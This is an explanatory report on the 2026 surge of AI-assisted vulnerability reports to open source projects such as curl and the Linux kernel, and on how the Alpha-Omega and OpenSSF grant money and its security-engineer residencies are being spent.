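curl was again spending about as many hours per confirmed flaw as it had before the slop, but its weekly work had more than tripled. The two-hour assumption may also be too low for 2026, since Stenberg notes in his slides that better reports take longer to process. A quick search is enough to reject a report about an invented function, but a maintainer has to read a subtle, mostly correct argument carefully.

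Each confirmed flaw creates further work, because somebody has to write a patch and an advisory and find out when the flaw entered the code. At these rates, curl went from confirming about one vulnerability every ten weeks in early 2025 to about one a week. In May, Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on this work. He already worked about 50 hours a week, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He wished more of the companies that rely on curl would pay for support so the project could hire more developers, but he expected little to change.

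Publishing a fix can bring in new reports. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes researchers who give each newly announced vulnerability and its patch to their AI models, then look for similar mistakes or gaps in the patch.

### Bugs that AI tools call vulnerabilities

Most of these reports describe the code accurately but overstate its danger. Over most of 2026, about 43% of curl's reports described ordinary bugs. Stenberg explains that AI tools try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. Often no real program would use that combination, or the problem would occur every time a program did, so its developers would notice it at once.

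Two scans with Anthropic's tools show the pattern. The first used Claude Mythos Preview. The Linux Foundation had asked Alpha-Omega to arrange access for open source projects, and Stenberg signed a contract for access. After weeks without it, somebody else ran the scan and sent him the results on May 6. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions.

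The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos Preview "primarily marketing", since other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl. Those tools had removed the easier bugs, which is also a reason not to judge the model by this result. Stenberg still valued AI scanning in general, and thought any project that had not tried it would probably find a huge number of flaws.

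The second scan came from OSS Scanner, the free service that Anthropic opened in October. curl's maintainers enrolled voluntarily, and on November 5 they received a single email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five of them to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

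VulnCheck's count of 19 rejections among 34 reports seems to describe the same batch before the team had finished reviewing it. The final result was worse for Anthropic, as the maintainers did not accept 40 of the 45 findings (89%) as vulnerabilities. However, 41 of the 45 identified a real problem. At two hours per report, the team would have spent 18 hours per vulnerability but only about two hours per real problem. Which figure is fairer depends on how much curl's users benefit from fixes to bugs that none of them had encountered. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. He also considered leaving the service if the findings stayed this trivial.

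The team confirmed only 11% partly because curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. It classed some findings as ordinary bugs when it would have accepted them as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

Stenberg complains that nearly all AI-written reports are too long. They run to hundreds of lines and are repetitive, while a good human reporter first explains the problem in a paragraph. But AI tools now often supply a working proof of concept, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job.

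### What curl's maintainers did about it

Some people told Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. He replied that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months, and that rejecting reports of real vulnerabilities because of how they were found would leave users exposed. In October, one report described a flaw serious enough for the team to bring its next release forward. Stenberg (2026) rated its severity high, which had happened only twice since 2021. A team that had stopped reading its reports could have missed the flaw. The same release also fixed 21 less severe vulnerabilities.

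curl's maintainers have tried two ways of making the work bearable. The first was to stop for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced that the project would handle no vulnerability reports in July, except for customers with paid support contracts. The CVE Program's rules require curl, as a CNA, to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, and Stenberg accepted the small risk of breaking them.

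The maintainers returned to features they had neglected, and some went on holiday. No emergency arose. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reported that no company bought a support contract to be covered during the break, and concluded that commercial users had not been worried. They may equally have been unaware of the break. The team had feared that many delayed reports would arrive in August, but only seven came in the first week, one of them valid (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, August 8).

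The lull ended in late October, when about ten reports a day arrived for several days running, and curl adopted a second measure. Since October 26, people have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and only high- and critical-severity flaws stay private. Over 90% of submissions in the last few years were below high severity. Stenberg does not expect public reports to take less work, but he hopes more people will share the work. He admits that attackers will have slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws.

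He would have liked to refuse the most trivial ones, but the CVE Program has an appeals process. If curl declines to issue a CVE for a real vulnerability, another body can issue it.

### Duplicates on the Linux kernel's private list

The kernel's security team went through the same change on a larger scale. In 2025 Greg Kroah-Hartman said the team received about one hallucinated report a week, which he thought was "not bad" compared with other projects (LWN, *Quote of the week*, 2025). Willy Tarreau, another member of the team, said in a comment published by Willison (2026) in April that the security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the past year that had risen to perhaps ten a week, and the increase was slop. Since the beginning of 2026 the list had received five to ten a day. Tarreau said most of these were correct, and the team had brought in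 more maintainers to help.

Tarreau also noted that maintainers had begun to receive reports of the same bug from two people using similar tools. By May, duplicates were so common that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the private list "almost entirely unmanageable". In a message quoted in the LWN item *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*, he complained that people spent all their time forwarding reports or explaining that the bug had been fixed weeks earlier.

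Duplicate reports are a bigger problem on a private list because people outside the team cannot see what others have sent. Each person reports the same bug in good faith, and somebody has to answer every report. On a public list, they could check for existing reports first.

Torvalds argued that bugs found with AI are by definition not secret. If several researchers find a bug with the same tool, an attacker can too, so an embargo protects users less than it used to. The kernel developers' *security bugs* documentation page requires anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Reporters should still keep any test that reproduces the bug to themselves and only mention that they have one.

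The rule is stricter than curl's, which depends on a flaw's severity rather than on how someone found it. It is also debatable, because a bug that three researchers found in a day is probably within an attacker's reach, but one that a single researcher found after an expensive search may not be. The kernel team bases its view on experience and has not published a count of duplicates.

At a conference the same month, Torvalds was more hopeful, describing AI-found bugs as "short-term pain" with long-term benefits, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*. He estimated that the last two kernel releases contained about 20% more changes than earlier ones because AI tools had increased development of all kinds.

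### How widespread the problem is

Few other projects have published figures. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Poireault in August that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 messages a month, up from around nine. That total includes general enquiries, and the team did not say how many of the reports were valid.

In April, Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects were also seeing more and better reports. People from 27 projects, including Firefox, Python, Git and Wireshark, said they were. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and people whose projects had a problem were more likely to answer. The poll shows that curl is not a special case, but it doesn't measure what share of open source projects are affected. The projects he lists are mostly well known, and tiny ones may still receive almost no reports.

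curl's figures deserve the most trust, since its policy is to publish every report it has dealt with, including the rejected ones, and outsiders can check the totals. Tarreau's figures are estimates by someone who reads the reports. Robinson's "hundreds at one time" and Torvalds's "unmanageable" describe how the situation looks to experienced people, and nobody can turn them into a rate.

The pace of reports also varies, so one project's worst week is a poor guide to a typical week. curl had a quiet August and a frantic October, while other security teams that Stenberg belongs to had no quiet period in July.

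Robinson links the change from slop to valid reports to the launch of Claude Mythos Preview and similar OpenAI programmes in spring 2026. The timing fits only loosely, because Anthropic announced its model in April and restricted access to it, while curl began receiving better reports in March and the kernel team at the start of the year. Publicly available models must already have been good enough to start the surge.

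### What the 2026 CVE count can show

The number of published CVEs has also risen sharply. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* counts 88,601 between January 1 and October 29, 2026, up 125.3% from the same period in 2025. Ulises Gascon, who wrote it, expects the annual total to reach around 100,000 for the first time. At the average pace up to October, it would be about 107,000.

curl has contributed to the increase. In May Stenberg predicted at least 60 CVEs for the project in 2026. It had passed that number by mid-October, with about 30 in the first half of the year, ten in September and 22 in the October release.

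These totals are not evidence that software has become less safe. Most of the flaws were in the code long before anyone reported them, and each fix makes a program safer for users who install it. The totals also do not measure how many flaws AI found, because they include flaws found by any method, in both commercial and open source software.

Record-keeping also affects CVE totals, as it does for the Linux kernel. The OpenJS Foundation became responsible for three CVEs in 2025 and almost 150 in the first ten months of 2026. Gascon, who helps run its CVE work, writes that the foundation kept taking on more projects during that time, so part of the rise comes from covering more software. If other projects follow curl in setting stricter standards for minor vulnerabilities, the CVE count could fall while the number of reports keeps growing.

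A CVE count does not measure maintainers' work, because rejected reports do not receive CVEs. The 45 findings from OSS Scanner will add only five CVEs, though curl's team had to assess them all. Gascon says the maintainers of Lodash close around 95% of the reports they receive, including many with a proof of concept that runs. They may therefore have turned down about 19 reports for every CVE they issued.

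### The Linux Foundation's survey

In summer 2026, the Linux Foundation's research department surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open source projects. OpenSSF, the software company ActiveState and another Linux Foundation body, LF AI & Data, sponsored the survey. The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* reports that false positives from scanning tools increase workloads by 30%, while AI coding tools speed up development by 17%.

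The first figure is consistent with what maintainers describe, but it covers false positives from scanners that teams chose to run, not reports from strangers. Many of the respondents also work for companies with paid security staff. The figures are self-reported rather than taken from timesheets, so they are better evidence that false positives are a common burden than of exactly how large that burden is.

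Other survey answers concern the work that follows a fix, as ActiveState's chief executive, Abby Kearns, describes in OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). Of the practitioners surveyed, 83% were concerned about the extra maintenance that comes with a high volume of updates, and 44% felt prepared for it. Some 58% said they were shipping code faster than security reviewers could check it. AI tools also seem to be increasing the amount of software that needs updating, since 60% said the tools had raised the number of outside components in their code and only 16% said they had reduced it.

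Every vulnerability that curl's team fixes becomes an update for others to install. When respondents were asked why they postponed such fixes, 28% chose the risk of breaking something and 22% chose a lack of time. More maintainers could help with the lack of time but would do less about the risk of breakage, unless they also tested updates more thoroughly.

Only 30% of the teams had a person or group dedicated to AI-related security threats. Among those that did, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the rest. Money may explain part of the difference, since an organisation that can afford a dedicated security role can probably also afford more developers. Kearns notes that the report describes a similar link, between having such a role and feeling prepared, as only a correlation.

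## Who gave the money and how it is handed out

The March announcement lists seven donors, but Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns Google DeepMind, so the money came from five companies. Only AWS announced its share at the time, though readers can guess the other shares from those donors' statements.

### Probably five equal shares

Kotsovinos and Flynn described a joint pledge by Google, Amazon, Anthropic, "Microsoft/GitHub" and OpenAI. AWS also named five companies, including Microsoft but not GitHub, while GitHub included itself but not Microsoft. AWS gave $2.5 million, exactly what each company would give if the five split the $12.5 million equally.

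Anthropic's figure is also consistent with the March grant. When it launched Project Glasswing on April 7, Anthropic wrote that it had donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and another $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Zemlin repeated both figures the same day. Neither Anthropic nor Zemlin mentioned the March grant, so a reader could take the $2.5 million for a second donation.

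The $2.5 million donation that Anthropic announced with Glasswing was probably its contribution to the $12.5 million grant. The amount matches a one-fifth share of the grant, the recipients are the same two bodies, and Anthropic described a donation it had already made. Zemlin would also have had good reason to say so if the money had been extra. If so, only $1.5 million of the $4 million in donations that Anthropic announced with Glasswing was new.

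The other three shares are unconfirmed. Google and GitHub gave only the joint total in their posts. Microsoft and OpenAI each supplied a quotation for the Linux Foundation's press release but did not mention a sum. The equal split is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

It is unclear how much of the money is new. AWS, Google and Microsoft already funded Alpha-Omega, whose annual budget is over $7 million. AWS called its $2.5 million "additional", but Google and Microsoft have not said whether their shares include their usual contributions. If all the money is extra, the grant adds about 21 months of Alpha-Omega's normal budget. The donors have not published a payment schedule. Google called the money a pledge and GitHub called it a commitment, and companies can pay either over several years.

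AWS came closest to stating a restriction on how the two bodies may use the money. It wrote that the donors had set it aside to help projects fix vulnerabilities faster, which suggests a preference for work done after vulnerabilities are found.

### GitHub's own fund

On the same day, GitHub announced that it was adding a separate $5.5 million to the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, its own training programme for maintainers. That money is part cash and part credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud, but GitHub did not give the split.

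For the fund's April session, GitHub offered each project $10,000, $100,000 in Azure credits, a subscription to its AI coding assistant and three weeks of security training. If the whole $5.5 million were given out in packages like this, it would cover 50 projects, with $500,000 of it in cash. The real number of projects may be lower, because part of the money pays for the training. Projects can use the credits to run automated tests or a fuzzer, but not to pay for maintainers' time, which is what curl's team needed most.

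By March the fund had supported 138 projects with more than 200 maintainers. GitHub credits it with 191 new CVEs and with finding and resolving more than 600 leaked secrets, such as passwords accidentally left in public code. GitHub concluded that funding works best when the payer ties it to specific security improvements.

GitHub also promised to improve its private inbox for security reports and reduce the burden of low-quality reports. The curl project had stopped using that inbox about two weeks earlier.

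### What Alpha-Omega is

Google and Microsoft started Alpha-Omega in February 2022 with a joint grant of $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports* page. AWS became the third main funder. Alpha-Omega's backers now also include the bank Citi and the donors of the March grant.

OpenSSF explains that the "Alpha" in Alpha-Omega means working closely with the maintainers of the most critical projects, while "Omega" means running automated security analysis on at least 10,000 widely used projects and advising their maintainers.

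Alpha-Omega is a Linux Foundation project and does not appear to be a separate legal entity. Anthropic paid its donation through the Linux Foundation, which also employs Alpha-Omega's administrative staff.

Alpha-Omega's relationship to OpenSSF is confusing because descriptions of it vary. Alpha-Omega called itself "an OpenSSF project" in 2022 and an "associated project" in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). AWS placed it inside OpenSSF, but the Linux Foundation's March release presents the two side by side. For a time, even OpenSSF had not settled the matter. Its *organizational structure overview* lists as an unfinished task defining and documenting how OpenSSF governs the relationship.

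Alpha-Omega has its own members, budget and leadership team, and that team chooses the grants. It reports regularly to OpenSSF's technical council and keeps its public records under OpenSSF's GitHub account. OpenSSF also counts Alpha-Omega's grants among its own results, so adding the two bodies' totals would count the same money twice.

### Who decides

The donors largely decide how Alpha-Omega spends their money. In 2024 the core leadership team had one member each from Microsoft, Google and AWS, plus Michael Winser, who co-founded Alpha-Omega while at Google and had since left the company. According to the annual report, the four had made every significant decision unanimously. The report does not explain what would happen if they disagreed.

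The team now has seven members, five of whom work for Microsoft, Google or AWS. The other two are Winser and Mirko Swillus, who previously ran the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public programme that pays for open source work. None of the seven works for Anthropic or OpenAI, the newest member companies.

This arrangement gives Alpha-Omega people who know the software well, since several of them run open source security teams at their companies. It also lets employees of large users of open source choose which projects to strengthen. Most of the known recipients, such as Python, Rust and Node.js, are so widely used that almost any funder would consider them. A conflict of interest would be easier to spot among the rejected applications, but Alpha-Omega does not publish those.

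### How a project applies

Alpha-Omega used to accept applications at any time. It has since acknowledged that this led to unpredictable waits and uneven funding, and it now runs four 12-week rounds a year. The change took a while, since a quarterly model was already the plan in December 2023, according to public meeting notes that OpenSSF shares online.

Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply* page describes three stages over three months. In the first month, applicants submit a short form. An applicant can be a single project, a foundation that covers many projects, or a service that a whole ecosystem relies on, but it must have a recognised open source licence. In the second month, a member of Alpha-Omega's team helps applicants whose projects fit the fund's aims to write a full proposal, which must explain why their software is critical, what its security problems are, what they want to achieve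 and how they will measure success. In the third month, Alpha-Omega decides which proposals to fund and pays the grants.

If Foldaway, the invented library with two volunteer maintainers, began receiving large numbers of reports on November 1, its maintainers would have missed the October application window. They could apply in January and would receive money in March at the earliest. The process suits planned work, such as an audit or a year's salary, better than an emergency. In its plans for 2025, Alpha-Omega proposed a "Corps of Engineers", a group of security experts who could advise smaller projects during a crisis.

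Foldaway might struggle to win a grant. At the 2023 meeting, Winser said that Alpha-Omega looked for broad or deep impact and for work that could start immediately. According to the annual report, the fund also prefers organisations that can already hire and manage security staff, which Foldaway's two volunteers probably can't do. They are more likely to benefit indirectly, for example if the foundation behind their programming language receives a grant and shares its tools or advice.

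Successful applicants sign an agreement with few deadlines or fixed targets. Alpha-Omega argues that rigid milestones can stifle open source work, which is almost the opposite of the lesson GitHub drew from its fund. Instead, it motivates recipients by making later grants depend on meaningful progress. Recipients must publish a short report every month, attend monthly discussions with other recipients, and write blog posts at the beginning, middle and end of the grant.

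These rules make the recipients' work fairly easy to follow, while Alpha-Omega's own decisions are less visible. Alpha-Omega promises a public meeting every month, but the shared notes record only one after February 2024, held in September 2025 with two named attendees. Other meetings may have taken place without notes.

### How large the grants are

In 2024 Alpha-Omega made 20 grants to 15 organisations, averaging $227,445. Of the money, 63% went to security staff, 15% to package registries, 14% to audits and repairs, and 9% to experiments. A package registry is a central store from which programmers download components, so a security improvement there can protect every package in it.

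Individual grants vary in size. The Rust Foundation started its security programme in 2022 with $460,000, and Alpha-Omega gave the Python Software Foundation $160,000 to keep a security developer. Audits can be much cheaper. In 2025, Alpha-Omega spent $1.25 million on more than 60 audits, or about $21,000 each.

The published yearly totals do not agree with one another.

| Year | Total | Recipients |
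|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over $2.8 million | 10 grants to 8 organisations |
| 2024 | $4.5 million (Alpha-Omega) or nearly $6 million (OpenSSF) | 20 grants to 15 organisations |
| 2025 | Over $7 million (Alpha-Omega) or $5.8 million (OpenSSF) | 14 projects, plus over 60 audits and other engagements |

A change in accounting may explain the difference for 2024. Alpha-Omega used to count a grant in the year it paid the money, but from 2024 it counted each grant in the year the recipient used the money. OpenSSF's figure of nearly $6 million may therefore be what Alpha-Omega paid out in 2024. For 2025, OpenSSF may have left out some of the audits. OpenSSF's 2023 average of just over $350,000 per grant is also doubtful, because $2.8 million divided by ten grants is $280,000. Dividing by the eight organisations gives $350,000.

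In March 2026, the Linux Foundation said Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million since 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the annual report, which put the total at nearly $8.6 million by the end of 2024. Adding the $7 million for 2025 gives about $15.6 million, leaving a gap of more than $4 million. Grants from early 2026 could account for some of the gap, and the larger figure may include money that Alpha-Omega had promised but not yet paid.

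Little goes on administration. Alpha-Omega reported that over 91% of donations in 2024 reached grant recipients.

### Results before the March grant

Some earlier grants paid for clearly defined work. In 2024 the FreeBSD Foundation, which supports the FreeBSD operating system, received $137,500 for an audit of the system's code and a review of its development process. The security company Synacktiv examined bhyve, the part of FreeBSD that lets one machine run several virtual computers. It found critical flaws that could let an attacker break out of a virtual computer and into the machine running it. FreeBSD's security team then worked on fixes and published advisories.

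Another grant went to the security company Trail of Bits for work on Homebrew, a tool for installing open source software. The company gave every package in Homebrew's official index a signed record of where and how it was built. Users can check this record to detect tampering. Trail of Bits described Homebrew as the first major package system to cover its whole index this way.

Alpha-Omega was less successful when it tried to help thousands of projects at once. One of its goals for 2024 was to rid the 10,000 most important projects of critical vulnerabilities. The company OpenRefactory scanned more than 9,000 packages for common flaws and reported 75 bugs, 30 of them high-severity. Alpha-Omega concluded that open source projects were "remarkably secure" and that most problems came from outdated dependencies.

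That conclusion looks too optimistic now that Anthropic has reported more than 5,000 suspected vulnerabilities to 680 projects. OpenRefactory's scan probably missed a good deal, although the two searches are not directly comparable. OpenRefactory looked for a narrower range of flaws, and many of Anthropic's findings may be wrong or trivial.

Alpha-Omega had also hoped to spread better security practices to these projects, but admitted that it "did not get this done". Maintainers of smaller projects said they did not want "even more work". Many already worked on their projects at night and at weekends, and Alpha-Omega wrote that adding money would not be a quick fix. This matters for the March grant because one of its objectives is again to reach 10,000 projects.

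A smaller experiment worked better. Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, depends on more than 700 other projects. Alpha-Omega paid Airflow's maintainers to contact the people behind some of these projects and offer help. According to Alpha-Omega's *2024 Grantee Outcomes by Investment*, the Airflow team chose 16 projects for the first round. Maintainers of seven replied, and most were willing to accept or make improvements. The team found that maintainers often ignored automated reports but responded to other maintainers, especially those whose own software depended on theirs. Many wanted attention, feedback and code contributions more than money.

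This work is hard to scale. In five months, one team contacted 16 projects and heard back from fewer than half. At that rate, reaching 10,000 projects in five months would take more than 600 such teams. AI tools could shorten the technical work, but the Airflow result suggests that someone the maintainers trust would still have to approach them.

### What OpenSSF received and did

Neither OpenSSF nor the Linux Foundation has published OpenSSF's share of the $12.5 million. Alpha-Omega probably received most of it. AWS described its $2.5 million as an investment in Alpha-Omega, and GitHub described the entire $12.5 million as support for Alpha-Omega's work. In 2025, OpenSSF's technical council awarded just over $660,000 to 14 technical projects, less than a tenth of what Alpha-Omega paid out. But AWS also wrote that both Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would receive funding, and Anthropic named both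 as recipients of its donation.

OpenSSF does most of its work through its members and volunteers. At the end of 2025 it had 117 member organisations, and its free courses had drawn nearly 20,000 enrolments that year. In March 2026 it wrote that the new money would help it provide "active resources and dedicated projects" for maintainers sorting and processing AI-generated security reports.

On November 9, the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* announced a new OpenSSF guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. OpenSSF had also joined Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC), which works on common standards and guidance for AI security, and had supported the Linux Foundation's summer survey. The guide is the most directly useful of these to maintainers, and it could reach far more of them than individual grants can. It is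 unclear whether the March grant paid for any of this work.

### Where the money has gone since March

Alpha-Omega has continued to make grants, but outsiders can't tell which use the new money. In April the Apache Software Foundation announced $250,000 from Alpha-Omega for its Responsible AI initiative, alongside a separate $1.5 million from Anthropic. Apache wants to raise $10 million for the initiative and run it for at least three years. Alpha-Omega's donation came about three weeks after the March announcement, so it may have been an early use of the new money, or Alpha-Omega may have agreed to it beforehand.

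In September and October, Alpha-Omega's *Blog* reported on work the fund was supporting. It published the results of audits of vLLM, a program for running large language models, and Mbed-TLS, an encryption library, and described the first comprehensive outside audit of Hex, the package registry for Erlang and related programming languages. The Rust Foundation used Alpha-Omega's support to appoint an engineer to work on how Rust packages reach users.

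Alpha-Omega has not published a running total of its spending from the $12.5 million. It released its report on 2024 in January 2025, so figures for 2026 should appear early in 2027 if it keeps to that schedule.

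## The security engineers the grant pays for

Alpha-Omega's most visible spending since March has been on people. Its Security Engineer in Residence (SEIR) programme pays engineers to do security work inside one ecosystem, meaning a programming language or platform and its packages, registries and community. In *Human Connections in a Sea of Automation*, Swillus presented the programme as the fund's practical answer to the flood of AI-generated reports.

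Alpha-Omega paid for similar posts before the grant. Its *Grant Recipients* page shows that it funded one at the Python Software Foundation in 2022, and Ruby Central, the nonprofit that runs Ruby's package registry, later used Alpha-Omega money to keep an engineer in residence. In 2026 Alpha-Omega supported many such posts at once and gave them the common purpose of helping maintainers cope with AI.

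In *Join the Fight*, Yser, a security manager at Microsoft, imagined a worldwide network of volunteer experts whom a small project could call in an emergency, much as people who can't afford a lawyer turn to pro bono services. For smaller communities, Yser also suggested paying a "firefighter" a stipend of perhaps $50,000.

### What the engineers do

According to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* page, an organisation within each ecosystem, rather than Alpha-Omega itself, contracts the engineers with the help of a grant. Maintainers therefore deal with someone from an organisation they already know. This probably helps, because in the Apache Airflow experiment, maintainers often ignored automated reports but answered other maintainers.

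The role has six duties. The table shows what each might mean for Foldaway, the invented library that unpacks archives.

| Duty | What the engineer might do for Foldaway |
|---|---|
| Find and validate | Notice that Foldaway never checks file names, and build an archive that proves the flaw is real |
| Support remediation | Explain the flaw to the two volunteers, judge how serious it is and help write the patch |
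| Rapid response | Sort the reports when dozens arrive at once, or find a temporary workaround if attackers strike first |
| Build maintainer trust | Give the volunteers usable advice and work through problems with them |
| Make it repeatable | Turn the check into a tool or prompt that works on other libraries |
| Collaborate across ecosystems | Tell engineers elsewhere, whose own archive libraries may contain the same mistake |

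The example is realistic. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Defending our ecosystem against AI threats* (2026) lists a similar flaw in Erlang's code for handling zip files.

The engineers are there to add capacity, and Alpha-Omega says their role is "not an audit or enforcement function". The Eclipse Foundation, one of the recipients, says maintainers keep ownership. It intends to judge its engineers by trust, accuracy and practical risk reduction rather than by how many vulnerabilities they find. That avoids rewarding them for reporting trivial flaws, although trust and risk reduction are much harder to measure.

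The engineers' duties can also conflict, since finding flaws adds to maintainers' work, while helping with fixes reduces it. Alpha-Omega requires the engineers to validate findings before passing them on, but curl's team found that even accurate reports can be overwhelming.

The programme started in May 2026 with six-month engagements, and Alpha-Omega has since renewed it for another six months. Some engineers started later than others, so the second term should end around spring 2027 or slightly after.

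### The 11 ecosystems and the $12.5 million

Alpha-Omega lists 11 funded ecosystems:

- Rust
- PHP
- JavaScript and Node.js
- Ruby
- Perl
- Erlang and Elixir
- Drupal, a system for building websites
- Eclipse, a large family of Java software and developer tools
- FreeBSD
- the Linux kernel
- OSTIF

The last, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), is a nonprofit that arranges security audits for many unrelated projects, so it isn't really an ecosystem.

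The Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* makes the clearest link to the March announcement, stating that part of the $12.5 million pays for the foundation's engineer. The FreeBSD Foundation comes close by naming the seven March donors as the source of the initiative behind its grant, but it does not mention the total. The PHP Foundation (2026) describes the March announcement just before its own grant, and the Eclipse Foundation refers to new funding that Alpha-Omega announced earlier in the year.

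The other recipients' link to the March money is inferred. The Rust Foundation calls the PHP and Drupal grants parallel to its own, and the Eclipse Foundation describes those for Rust, FreeBSD and Node.js as similar, so the March money probably pays for most of the programme. A grant from Alpha-Omega alone doesn't prove the link, because the fund had already supported Rust, Node.js, Eclipse, FreeBSD, Ruby and the Linux kernel before 2026.

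The grant's connection to Perl is less certain. The CPAN Security Group, which looks after Perl's main package archive, set up a task force in April, a month before the date Alpha-Omega gives for the start of the programme. The group's *Announcing the April Task Force* (2026) connects its funding to an open letter that OpenSSF published in September 2025, when the major package registries were asking for steadier investment.

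FreeBSD and Perl each received $250,000. If all 11 recipients had received that much for the first six months, the programme would have cost $2.75 million, or 22% of the $12.5 million. A second term at the same cost would bring the total to $5.5 million, or 44%. The actual cost could be well above or below these estimates, since some recipients pay several full-time researchers and others may have received closer to Yser's $50,000.

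### One engineer for a whole ecosystem: Rust and Node.js

The Rust Foundation hired one full-time engineer, Jacob Finkelman. He has been on the team for Cargo, Rust's package manager, since 2018, so he knows well which packages depend on which. The foundation's earlier security work focused on the package registry and Rust's own infrastructure. Finkelman's job extends that work to the packages themselves, known as crates.

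He is supposed to ease the triage bottleneck by separating exploitable flaws from noise before anything reaches a maintainer, and to be a contact for outside reports, including those from Project Glasswing. PHP also chose a single full-time post.

Finkelman spent much of his first month, June, finding out what would be useful. In the Rust Foundation's *My First Month as AI Security Engineer in Residence*, he describes talking to Rust developers with strong opinions about AI, deciding which crates to examine first, and scanning more than 200 of them with Scrutineer, Alpha-Omega's open source scanner. Many of the findings were valid bugs, which he then had to raise with the crates' owners. He was still unsure which bugs to keep under embargo and which to post publicly.

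This approach is limited by how many owners one person can deal with. Yser reports that roughly half of the code repositories in Alpha-Omega's early AI scans had flaws that warranted triage. If that held for 200 crates, Finkelman would have about 100 to follow up on in the remaining five months of his first term, or nearly one every working day. Some would need only a short message, but a difficult flaw could take days. He also can't make owners release fixes, so if they respond slowly, faster scanning would mainly lengthen the list of known, unpatched flaws.

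Node.js also relies on one person, Ulises Gascón, whom the OpenJS Foundation funds in partnership with his company, NodeSource. But Wagar-Dirks writes in *Announcing the Node.js AI Security Engineer in Residence* that Gascón was already doing most of the work and needed no time to settle in. He coordinated CVEs for OpenJS projects and had completed an earlier engagement for Alpha-Omega in 2025.

Some of the work would presumably have happened without the grant, which makes it harder to say what the new money adds. Gascón says the grant gives him time to do the work properly and to make it useful beyond the projects he maintains.

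Gascón focuses mainly on the decisions surrounding a fix. In his post for Alpha-Omega, he explains that the code change is usually small, but people handling their first advisory get stuck on whether the report is valid and what to do next. He is therefore writing standard answers for recurring kinds of reports, such as those about programs that fail when given very deeply nested data. He also plans to publish his AI-assisted triage system, which has more than 16 reusable components covering each stage from acknowledging a report to announcing the fix.

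Gascón also uses AI to check patches. Several AI systems review every non-trivial security patch without access to one another's verdicts, and a person reviews it too. The AI reviews could catch mistakes that a tired maintainer would miss. But the systems may all miss the same kinds of mistakes, so the human review remains important.

Node.js risks depending too much on Gascón. He is the first contact for vulnerabilities in Express, Lodash, Webpack and other OpenJS projects. He also advises maintainers during supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a package to deliver harmful code to everyone who installs it. Two emergencies in the same week could leave him little time for ordinary reports. Publishing his methods reduces this risk somewhat, but only if other maintainers have time to learn them.

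### Two specialised roles at Eclipse

The Eclipse Foundation divided the work between two people. Alessia Nardotto, a security analyst, handles incoming reports and incidents. She checks whether findings are real, coordinates fixes and keeps the team's response plans up to date. Miruna Sandor, an application security engineer, builds automated pipelines that use language models and older security tools to find and triage flaws.

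This addresses a problem that the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation ran into when reports increased and it had to rebuild its tools while struggling to keep up using the old ones. At Eclipse, Nardotto should handle most of any surge in reports, leaving Sandor free to build something that makes the next surge easier to handle.

Sandor will also compare the AI pipelines with established scanners. The results could help other recipients, because an AI scan is not worth paying for if it mostly repeats a cheaper tool's findings.

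Both engineers join a security team that has issued CVEs for more than ten years and has taken part in Project Glasswing since it began. This gives them colleagues and working procedures that a lone engineer in a smaller ecosystem may lack.

The design could fail when findings have to be turned into fixes. Nardotto and Sandor can explain a flaw and submit a patch, but a maintainer still has to review and release it. A successful pipeline would produce more valid findings, and so more work for maintainers. The Eclipse Foundation acknowledges that each finding needs a maintainer with the time and support to fix it, but the two new posts provide only some of that support. The foundation plans to begin by inviting some projects to take part in reviews, which at least lets it control the pace.

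### FreeBSD pays people who can write the patches

FreeBSD used its grant to pay for more time from people who already knew the system. In June, FOSS Force's *FreeBSD Launches AI-Assisted Project to Find and Fix Vulnerabilities* (2026) put the grant at $250,000. The FreeBSD Foundation's full announcement, which Kamdem posted on the project's forum, confirms the figure.

The money pays for several part-time engineers on fixed-term contracts. Mark Johnston and Pierre Pronchery were already members of FreeBSD's security team, and Tuukka Pasanen works on automation and infrastructure. The engineers start with the kernel, then move to the programs that come with the operating system, and finally to the collection of outside software that users can install.

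FreeBSD uses AI only to find and analyse flaws. A person then confirms each one and writes the patch by hand. This is a cautious choice for an operating system, where a bad patch can affect every program on the machine.

The bottleneck is the small number of people who can safely change FreeBSD's code. Paying existing team members for more hours helps immediately because they need no training, but it adds few people, so the project still depends on the same experts. If one of them leaves or can't work more hours, the project can't quickly find a replacement, even with a larger budget.

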